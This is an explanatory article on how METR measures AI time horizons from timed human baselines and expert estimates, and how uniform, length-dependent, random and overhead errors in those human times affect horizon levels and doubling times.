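# How errors in human task times affect AI time horizons and doubling times

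## How do human task times become a horizon and a doubling time?

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the AI takes. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, proposed this measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) described the method and reported that the horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of horizons against release dates is now commonly cited in debates about the speed of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at UC Berkeley, notes that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped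 fuel calls for a slowdown in AI development.

A time horizon is a statistical estimate expressed in human task time. The task times come from timing people at work, supplemented by guesses where no usable record exists. Errors in these times can affect the level of the horizons, their growth rate, or both, depending on how the horizons and their trend are calculated.

### From timed attempts to a human time

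METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity work that a program can score. The first suite, TH1, has 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, called SWAA, are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes about three seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to 30 hours. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine learning research problems.

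METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it and timing them. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person making it is a baseliner. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start without prior context on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares their times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project.

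METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones. If three baseliners succeed in 20, 30 and 90 minutes, the human time of the task is the cube root of 20 × 30 × 90, or about 38 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of about 47. The geometric mean suits the later steps, which use only the logarithm of the human time, because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the individual times. Discarding failures removes nearly half the data on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, where 286 of the 558 baselines that Kwa and colleagues collected were successful.

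Some human times do not come from this procedure. The RE-Bench tasks are all assigned a fixed eight hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks in TH1. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the next suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Whether measured or estimated, each task's time is recorded as a single number, t, with no error bar.

### Fitting a curve to each AI

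The AI gets the same instructions as the baseliners and attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the success threshold at human level, such as the target score the baseliners were trying to reach.

Short tasks mostly end in success and long ones in failure, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve:

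p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task with human time t, while h and β are two numbers to estimate for that AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms the formula also has a simpler form, in terms of odds:

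p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An AI with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.87, a typical slope for the original study, has a predicted 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 65% at half an hour, 50% at one hour, 35% at two hours and 14% at eight hours. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood, i.e. it picks the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. In the notation of a research note that METR published in March 2026, the quantity to maximise is

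Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

summed over tasks, where S is the share of the AI's runs that succeeded on the task and w is a weight. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and w is one over the square root of the family's size, which stops a large family from dominating. METR fits each AI separately, so that nothing about one AI's results enters another's curve.

A 50% horizon describes an AI's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, which is around its horizon. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time leaves much of this variation unexplained, and the logistic curve averages over it.

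The same curve yields horizons at other success rates. For 80%, the odds are four to one, and solving (h/t)^β = 4 for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or about one fifth as long. The slope can be calculated from that ratio using the formula just given, which requires natural logs. Nguyen and Fithian use log base 2 instead, so their β measures the fall in log odds per doubling of task length. Dividing their β by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to natural logs. A slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87, which puts the 80% horizon at about one fifth of the 50% horizon. Putting 0.6 straight into the natural-log formula would incorrectly give one tenth.

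For some later AIs, the 80% horizon is about one tenth of the 50% horizon. In METR's note, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a slope near 0.59 in natural logs (0.41 per doubling). The slope is this shallow partly because of failures on very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though the AI's record had improved.

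The data may not support a separate slope for every AI. In METR's note, a single slope for all AIs predicted results on held-out task families better than any alternative tested. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope generally does better and took it as their starting point. The official horizons up to that time still came from separate slopes. Until March 3, 2026, the fit also mistakenly included a penalty term that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and changed those of earlier ones less.

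### From horizons to a doubling time

Release dates play no part up to this point. METR brings them in for the last step, an ordinary least-squares regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the date when the developer announced the AI. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope of the line counts doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is its reciprocal:

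T = 1/(slope of log2 h on date)

Two AIs are enough for a crude estimate of the doubling time. On TH1.1, the suite that succeeded TH1 in January 2026, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, which is 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. The two came out 986 days apart, on March 14, 2023, and November 24, 2025, so the doubling time is 151 days. On TH1, their horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 172 days. The TH1.1 estimate is shorter because GPT-4's horizon is lower on that suite and Claude Opus 4.5's is higher.

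The regression uses all the frontier AIs in the chosen period, and its results vary with the period and the suite. The last column below shows each doubling time as growth over a year.

| AIs released | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4× | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× | METR |
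| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× | METR |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× | METR |

The familiar "seven months" refers to the first two rows. When METR used TH1.1 horizons in the long series, but kept the TH1 values for AIs from before 2023, it again got 196 days. The recent trend changed more. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on TH1.1 than on TH1, but it is the doubling time that is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. The 131-day figure also predates the correction of the penalty term. By itself, that correction would flatten the trend a little, because it lowered the newest AIs' horizons the most.

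The suites differ mainly in their tasks. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 157 come from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also revised the human times of 26 tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

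By May 2026 the best AIs were becoming too capable for this suite as well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It released its third suite, TH2, in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the additions as more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Because the tasks changed along with the AIs, a difference between TH2's doubling time and the 131 days from TH1.1 would not by itself show that progress had sped up or slowed down.

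### Where the human times enter, and what the intervals cover

Human times enter this chain only as t in the logistic fit. If we plot an AI's success rate on each task against the task's human time, an error in a human time moves that task's point sideways but not up or down. The point moves by the same distance on every AI's plot, because METR uses the same human times for GPT-4 as for Claude Opus 4.6.

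The same error can still affect some AIs more than others. Suppose a task recorded at eight hours really takes four. The first GPT-4, which has a horizon of a few minutes, fails the task. Its curve predicts failure at either length, so correcting the error hardly changes its fit. For an AI with a six-hour horizon, a success on the task would be expected at four hours but would count as a success beyond its horizon at eight.

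Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon, because errors from the choice of tasks are highly correlated across AIs. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, it raises every AI's horizon. How far the slope can also be trusted when the human times contain errors depends on whether those errors are similar for short and long tasks.

The published intervals do not account for errors in human task times, because the procedure that produces them keeps those times fixed. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recalculates the results from the new sample. The original study did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1, the interval runs from 170 to 729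 minutes, so the upper end is more than four times the lower. For the doubling time since 2023, the upper end is 1.5 times the lower.

Each task in a new sample keeps its recorded human time. METR does not resample the baseliners or replace an estimate with another that an expert might have given. ErnestScribbler (2026) writes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, that METR treats each human time as "a precisely known quantity". The intervals still reflect some timing error, because independent errors scatter the tasks more widely around the curve and the resampling picks up some of that scatter together with real differences in difficulty. But if all the human times are too long, or if noise has flattened all the curves, each of the 10,000 samples has the same error and the interval forms around the wrong value. METR's March 2026 note lists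 noise in task lengths as a source of uncertainty outside the model, and its author felt less certain about that than about any other part of the modelling.

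## How large are the errors in human times, and of what kinds?

METR measured the noise in its human times from how much people's times differ on the same task. Its March 2026 note modelled each successful baseline time as the task's true time multiplied by a random factor, where the true time is the geometric mean METR would get from a very large number of successful baseliners. The factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here centred on zero. METR assumed that this curve has the same standard deviation for every task and estimated it at 0.78 in natural logs. For tasks with estimated times, the figure was 1.05.

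### Noise in baselines and in estimates

The invented task from the earlier example, with baselines of 20, 30 and 90 minutes, has the same spread, 0.78, that METR found across all tasks with more than one successful baseline. In natural logs, the three times are 0.64 below, 0.23 below and 0.87 above their geometric mean of 38 minutes. The squares of these distances add up to 1.21. Dividing by two, one less than the number of baselines, gives a variance of 0.61, and the square root of that is 0.78.

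One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of e^0.78, or 2.2. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so 80% of baselines should lie within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7 of the true time, which METR rounds to 3. For a task that truly takes an hour, a factor of 2.7 gives a range of 22 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes. METR found that a lognormal distribution fitted reasonably well and saw no clear sign that the size of the noise varied between tasks. ErnestScribbler gives a similar figure for the spread between people, a factor of 2.3 (0.83 in natural logs).

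To measure the error in the estimates, METR compared them with successful baselines made later on the same tasks, treating the baseline times as the true times. It found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 3.8 of the baseline time.

The standard deviation of 1.05 may slightly overstate the errors in the guesses, because the baselines also contain errors. If METR didn't correct for this, and each task had three baselines, the standard deviation for the guesses alone would be about 0.95. But 1.05 may be too low for the tasks where METR relies on guesses, because nobody tried or completed those tasks, and METR could only check guesses on tasks that somebody had completed.

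Averaging n independent baselines divides the variance of the noise by n, so the standard deviation falls from 0.78 to 0.78/√n. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many baselines.

| Basis of the human time | Standard deviation (natural logs) | 80% within a factor of | 95% within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
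| 4 baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

An expert's guess is therefore a worse guide to how long a task takes than timing one person once. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts per task at about four, but only successful attempts count towards the human time. In TH1, the 286 successful baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench cover roughly 80 tasks, or about three and a half per task.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they are only partly independent. A baseliner who works slowly may lengthen the measured times of several tasks, and if something slows down all baseliners, METR can't remove its effect on the average by hiring more of them.

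The share of human times that are estimates rose from about 12% in TH1 to 29% in TH1.1. METR timed people on all the SWAA tasks, so the share among the other TH1.1 tasks is around 40%. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR (2026) had baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Kwa and colleagues based their estimates on information such as the lengths of similar tasks with baselines, and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone worked through the task without following the strict rules for a baseline. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, described a task whose human time he thought was only estimated. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Someone who knows the published attacks on MD5 has a large head start, which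 makes it hard to say how long "a skilled person" would need.

### Four kinds of error

How an error affects a horizon depends on both the error's size and how it relates to the length of the task. In the formulas below, t is the recorded human time, as before, and τ is the true human time.

A uniform error multiplies every human time by the same factor:

t = c · τ

If METR's baseliners took 1.5 times as long as the workers they stand for, on five-minute and eight-hour tasks alike, c would be 1.5.

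With a length-dependent error, the factor changes as tasks get longer. The simplest version is

t = c · τ^γ

where γ = 1 brings back the uniform case. If γ is above one, the records exaggerate the ratio between long and short tasks, and if it is below one they understate it.

Kwa and colleagues found a strong case of this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Annotators had sorted the problems into bands by estimated fix time, and Kwa and colleagues assigned each problem the geometric mean of its band's limits. Problems in the band below 15 minutes thus got 3.9 minutes, but when METR's baseliners tried four of them, their times had a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. Two problems from the band of one to four hours, recorded at 120 minutes, took 131.6 minutes on average. The estimates were thus too short by a factor of eight for the shorter problems and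 about right for the longer ones. This turned a fourfold difference in length into a 31-fold one, which corresponds to a γ of about 2.5. Six problems are too few to estimate γ precisely, and part of the gap arises because the annotators were estimating times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.

Classical error is random scatter of the recorded value around the true one:

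log t = log τ + u

where u averages zero and is unrelated to τ. A single baseline is the standard example. The task has its true time, and chance decides whether METR happens to hire someone fast or someone slow. Because the noise comes on top of the real differences between tasks, the recorded times are more spread out than the true ones.

Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, has the scatter the other way round:

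log τ = log t + v

where v averages zero and is unrelated to t. The RE-Bench tasks, with their fixed eight hours, come close to this. Their success threshold is the average score that people reached in about that time, so the times that people would really need to reach it presumably scatter around eight hours, while the recorded times do not vary at all. With Berkson error, the true times are more spread out than the recorded ones.

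Classical error exaggerates the longest and shortest recorded times, but Berkson error does not. Suppose half the tasks in a suite truly take two hours and half take eight, and classical error either halves or doubles each time with equal probability. The recorded times will be one, four and sixteen hours. Every task recorded at sixteen hours really takes eight, and every task recorded at one hour really takes two. Now suppose the recorded times are two and eight hours, with Berkson error of the same size. The tasks recorded at eight hours truly take four or sixteen, with a geometric mean of eight. METR's expectation that the recorded times for most of its longest tasks are overestimates therefore depends on the noise being largely classical.

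The error in a researcher's guess can be of either type. A researcher who judges each task separately and writes down how long it seems to take will produce classical error, because some tasks look longer than they are and others shorter, and the researcher doesn't adjust extreme guesses toward the average. A quality-assurance run probably also produces classical error, since it is essentially one more timed attempt.

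But a careful forecaster who knows little about a task will guess close to the time similar tasks have taken, and will guess 20 hours only on strong evidence. If the guess is the best one possible given what the forecaster knows, the remaining error is unrelated to the guess, which makes it a Berkson error. Guesses based on the lengths of similar tasks tend to have errors of this kind. The estimates in TH1 drew on both sources of information, so their errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds.

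METR modelled the errors in its estimates as classical. The figure of 1.05 cannot confirm this, because classical and Berkson errors can have the same typical size. A regression of log baseline time on log estimate, for the tasks that have both, would be more informative. The slope would be one if the error were purely Berkson and below one if it were classical. Noise in the baselines would make the slope less precise but would not bias it, because the baselines are the outcome in that regression.

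### Biases with a known direction

Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but several features of METR's procedure make the human times systematically too long or too short. The largest recorded gap comes from lack of context. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors' times on some real issues from METR's own code with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor needed 81. METR accepts that its human times are probably too long for expert maintainers, though they may be right for the new hire or freelancer it has in mind.

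Counting only successful attempts shortens the human times. Suppose two baseliners finish a task in one and two hours and a third gives up after six. METR would record 1.4 hours. If the third had carried on and finished after eight, the human time would be 2.5 hours. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can use the failed attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. METR left failures out partly because many had causes that would not apply to an AI, such as boredom, or a pay scheme that made it profitable to abandon a hard task and start another. In the interview, Rein added that using failures well would take more attempts per task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

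The choice of average matters as well. According to a January 2026 note from METR, arithmetic means would be about 25% higher than geometric ones. This agrees well with the measured noise. For n baselines with lognormal noise of standard deviation σ, the expected ratio of the two averages is

arithmetic mean / geometric mean = e^((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n))

With σ = 0.78, the ratio of the expected arithmetic mean to the expected geometric mean is 1 for one baseline, 1.22 for three and 1.26 for four, and it approaches 1.36 as the number of baselines grows. Switching to arithmetic means would therefore raise the time estimates more for tasks with many baselines than for tasks with few.

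Both averages are valid. The geometric mean estimates the time that half of the baseliners would beat, and the arithmetic mean estimates the average hours an employer would pay for over many hires. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicted AI performance better.

### Are the baseliners the right people?

All these figures describe the people METR hired. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that this group is too small and too unusual to represent "humans". About 140 engineers made the HCAST baselines, and METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin counts around three successful baselines per task, many of them by the same people. Witkin also criticises the hourly pay for rewarding slow work, since only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed.

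The objection about sampling is partly right, because the noise figures leave out any difference between METR's pool and the profession as a whole. The 0.78 measures only disagreement within the pool. If the pool is faster or slower than the profession, even a hundred baselines per task would give a precise but wrong value. However, Witkin goes too far in arguing that nobody could calculate valid confidence intervals for these times. Repeated work by the same people is a common problem in statistics, and resampling whole people instead of single attempts deals with much of it. The resulting intervals would apply to people like those in the pool, but not to all engineers.

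METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, but one of the original study's main authors addressed the general issue in METR's January note. The author accepts that top engineers would be faster and that other reasonable conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but says "the most important thing was to be consistent".

Even a rule that METR applies consistently can affect short and long tasks differently, so consistency protects less well against this than against uniform error. Baseliners fail more than half the time on many of the longer tasks, so dropping failed attempts probably shortens the recorded times of those tasks the most. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an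 answer. This overhead can make up most of a short task's recorded time but hardly any of a long one's. Both effects narrow the recorded gap between short and long tasks, which corresponds to a γ below one.

Witkin suspects the opposite, that people with the right expertise would be much faster on long tasks but could not be much faster on short ones. The comparison with METR's maintainers is slight evidence against this. The contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on three issues that took a maintainer five minutes, but only about 5.5 times slower on one that took 20 minutes, and the contractor's solution to that one still needed changes. All four issues are short, though, so they don't show how much faster an expert would be on a task recorded at eight hours.

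## Do systematic errors change the level, the growth rate or both?

If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is still right. If the factor changes with task length, the doubling time is wrong too. The algebra below derives both results from the logistic formula. It leaves out random noise, which affects the fitted curve differently. In the formulas, h₀, β₀ and T₀ are the horizon, slope and doubling time METR would get from the true human times, and h, β and T are the values it gets from the recorded times.

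### The same factor for every task

With true times, an AI's chance of success on a task is

p = σ(β₀(log h₀ − log τ))

Under uniform error the recorded time is t = c · τ, so log τ = log t − log c. Substituting this gives

p = σ(β₀(log(c · h₀) − log t))

This is the same curve moved sideways by log c. It is as steep as before, and it crosses 50% at c · h₀ instead of h₀:

h = c · h₀ and β = β₀

The result is exact because each curve that METR could fit to the true times can be shifted to give every task the same chance of success at its recorded time. Shifting the best fit to the true times therefore gives the best fit to the recorded times. The 80% horizon is also c times too long, so its ratio to the 50% horizon is correct.

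On the trend chart, log2 h = log2 h₀ + log2 c, so every AI's point moves up by the same distance. The regression line moves up with the points and keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change (T = T₀). If baseliners take twice as long as the professionals they stand for, the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are both double what they should be, but the crude doubling time calculated from those two AIs is still 151 days. When ErnestScribbler tried a systematic error as large as the spread between people, horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

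Uniform error does affect forecasts of when AI will reach a fixed threshold. If an AI has horizon h and the threshold is H, the wait along the trend is

wait = T · log2(H/h)

If the true horizon is only h/c, the wait grows by

delay = T · log2(c)

A factor of two therefore delays the forecast date by one doubling time, and a factor of ten delays it by 3.3. On the original study's 207-day trend, these delays are about seven months and 1.9 years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the study, argues that the trend is steep enough to make its forecasts of arrival dates fairly robust even to large measurement errors. How robust they are depends on the actual growth rate, which the post puts at one to four doublings per year. A tenfold error in the horizons moves a date by ten months at four doublings per year and by 3.3 years at one.

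Errors in the doubling time usually change a forecast more than errors in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues compared the two for a threshold of one month of work, or 167 hours. They started from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of the threshold. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach the threshold 4.8 years after o1's release. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time were twice as long.

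When AIs are eight doublings short of the threshold, an error of one eighth in the doubling time shifts the forecast date as much as a factor-of-two error in the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of 12 hours, is only 3.8 doublings short of the 167-hour threshold, so it takes a 26% error in the doubling time to match that factor of two. The level of the horizons therefore matters more for forecasts about the next year or two than it did for the forecasts METR made in 2025.

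The delay applies only if the threshold is fixed in true time. Someone who wants to know when METR's chart will show 167 hours can read the answer off the recorded trend, whatever c is. It also matters whose time counts as true. On the issues from METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, the AIs did about as well as expected from the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. One issue called for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed 93, and the AIs failed in all 30 runs.

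On this small sample, contractors' times are the better guide to what AIs can do. But an employer who wants to know when AI could do a month of an expert maintainer's work would have to divide METR's horizons by roughly 5 to 18. If the ratio were the same for long tasks as for these short ones, the date would be 2.3 to 4.2 doubling times later, or 1.3 to 2.4 years at 207 days per doubling.

### A factor that changes with task length

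For the power law t = c · τ^γ, log τ = (log t − log c)/γ. Substituting this into the curve for the true times gives

p = σ((β₀/γ)(log c + γ log h₀ − log t))

This is again a logistic curve in log t, with a new crossing point and a new slope:

h = c · h₀^γ and β = β₀/γ

Taking logarithms of the first formula gives log2 h = log2 c + γ log2 h₀. All distances between AIs on the trend chart are now γ times as large, and so is the slope of the regression line:

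T = T₀/γ

If m is the task length at which recorded and true times agree, the power law becomes t/m = (τ/m)^γ. Suppose m is one hour and γ is 1.2. A true horizon of one hour is then measured correctly, but a true horizon of four minutes is measured as 2.3 minutes, and one of eight hours as 12.1 hours. Because horizons below m are understated and those above it are overstated, measured growth is too fast, and a true doubling time of 180 days appears as 150 days.

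The stretch also makes the fitted curves shallower, so an 80% horizon that should be one fifth of the 50% horizon becomes about one seventh of it (1/5^1.2).

An error of this kind would not show up in the AIs' results. The stretched curve gives each task the same chance of success as the true one, so it fits the successes and failures equally well. The straight line through the horizons also fits equally well, because the stretch multiplies the line's rise and the scatter around it by the same γ. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential trend explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons, and they would have found the same if γ were 0.8 or 1.5. Detecting the error requires better human times for tasks of different lengths.

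### Why a wide range of lengths limits the damage

Suppose that recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and become gradually too long, until they are too long by a factor d for the longest. If the true lengths span a factor R from shortest to longest, then

γ = 1 + log2(d)/log2(R)

METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are recorded at twice their true length, the recorded lengths span a factor of 20,000, or 14.3 doublings, and γ is 14.3/13.3 = 1.075. The true doubling time is then 7.5% longer than the measured one, 211 days instead of 196. If the longest tasks are recorded at half their true length, γ is 0.925 and the true doubling time is 181 days.

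This arithmetic underlies METR's claim, in a January 2026 note, that even baselining errors correlated with task length would not affect the doubling time much, because the task lengths span such a wide range. The argument also applies to AIs, because their horizons span nearly the same range. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, which is 9,600 times as long.

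The table shows how much longer the true doubling time is than the measured one when the recorded times drift upward. When they drift downward, the true doubling time is shorter by the same percentages.

| Drift from shortest to longest | Lengths span 100× | Lengths span 1,000× | Lengths span 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 2× | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| 3× | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| 5× | 35% | 23% | 17% |
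| 10× | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Over the full range of task lengths, even errors large enough to make any single horizon badly wrong change the doubling time only moderately. Suppose Witkin is right that experts would outpace METR's baseliners mainly on long tasks. If experts were ten times faster on the longest tasks, the doubling time would rise from 196 days to 245. For it to double to 392 days, recorded times would have to drift from true times by a factor of 10,000 between the shortest and longest tasks.

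The same reasoning applies to the change of baseliners between suites. METR's employees made the SWAA baselines, while outside contractors made those for HCAST. If the employees are faster than the contractors would have been, the SWAA times are too short relative to the rest, which makes growth look too fast. The gap is probably small, because knowing METR's code helps little with SWAA tasks such as choosing which of four files contains a password. Even if the employees were five times faster, the true doubling time would be only about 17% longer than the estimate.

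METR goes a bit further in its note and says that the trend doesn't depend on whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That seems slightly too strong. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings, and a doubling time calculated from GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 alone would differ by 20% depending on which value is used. The effect is smaller in the regression because it includes many other AIs, but GPT-2 is the earliest of them and so has the most influence on the slope.

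The protection is also weaker over shorter periods. Horizons grew 91-fold from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so the first column of the table applies to the trend since 2023. If the times for long tasks are misjudged, the effect on that trend depends on where in the range the error begins.

METR's change of suites gives an unplanned test of the formula T = T₀/γ. METR published horizons on both TH1 and TH1.1 for seven AIs. Horizons fell for the older AIs and rose for the newer ones. GPT-4 1106, a version from November 2023, went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. A regression of the log TH1.1 horizons on the log TH1 horizons gives a slope of 1.26, so the new suite stretches the scale as a γ of 1.26 would. Dividing the 165-day doubling time on TH1 by 1.26 gives 131 days, the same as METR's figure on TH1.1. The closeness of the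 match is partly luck, because METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of AIs.

The stretch came mostly from new and altered tasks rather than timing errors, but the algebra is the same whatever the cause. It also explains why the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. GPT-2's horizon stayed the same as in TH1 and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%, so the distance between them went from 13.1 doublings to 13.2. The horizons of the GPT-4 models in the middle fell, which bent the trend slightly but didn't change its overall slope.

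### Errors that follow no power law

Real timing errors rarely grow at a constant rate from two-second tasks to 30-hour ones. They can still be handled with the same formulas, one stretch of the range at a time. If log recorded time is plotted against log true time, the steepness of the plot at a given length is the local slope:

local γ = d log t / d log τ

For AIs with horizons near that length, the local slope takes the place of γ. While the best AIs are in a region where it is below one, their recorded horizons grow more slowly than the true ones, and where it is above one they grow faster. Perfectly steady progress can therefore look like a speed-up or a slowdown when AIs move from one region into another. For the growth between two AIs, what counts is the average of the local slope between their horizons, and this depends only on the errors at the two ends:

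average γ = log(t₂/t₁)/log(τ₂/τ₁)

A fixed overhead is the simplest case. If every baseliner spends k minutes on reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, and τ is the time for the task proper, the recorded time is τ + k and

local γ = τ/(τ + k)

The local slope is one minus the overhead's share of the recorded time. Kwa and colleagues saw overhead take up 25% to 75% of the recorded time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, so the slope there is between 0.25 and 0.75. For an eight-hour task with five minutes of overhead, it is 0.99. Overhead therefore compresses the scale for short tasks but leaves it almost unchanged for long ones.

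A fixed overhead in human task times makes weak AIs look better than they are, because it makes up a larger share of their short horizons. If the overhead is two minutes, GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon on TH1.1 contains only 1.5 minutes of actual work, while Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon contains 318. Removing the overhead widens the gap between them from 6.5 doublings to 7.7 and shortens the crude doubling time from 151 days to 128. With one minute of overhead, the corrected doubling time would be 141 days.

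The long trend is mostly unaffected because METR timed the SWAA tasks differently. Its usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds to every baseline, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second task. For SWAA, METR built a separate web app whose timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person picks an answer. The shortest tasks therefore have almost no overhead, and the overhead on the longest is tiny relative to their length, so only the times in between are noticeably too long. This makes growth look too fast between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and too slow after that, but the total rise from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 is about right.

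Whether overhead is an error is debatable. METR wants its human times to represent someone like a freelancer, who also has to read the brief. But if people spend most of a ten-minute task finding out how to submit the answer, the task is a poor measure of whether an AI can do ten minutes of human work.

Counting only successful attempts makes long tasks seem shorter than they are. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. If everyone who hadn't finished by then gave up and METR discarded those attempts, the average of the remaining times would fall further below the task's true time as tasks got longer. This assumes that people's times vary around the true time with the standard deviation of 0.78 that METR measured.

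| True time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded time | Recorded as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | over 99% | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours | 94% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours | 54% |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours | 33% |

In this example, the average local slope is 0.78 between 30 minutes and eight hours, and below 0.3 between 8 and 16 hours. An AI whose true horizon rose from 8 hours to 16 would appear to have improved by a fifth. Kwa and colleagues likewise concluded that the longer tasks may take longer than recorded, in which case METR has been underestimating the pace of AI progress.

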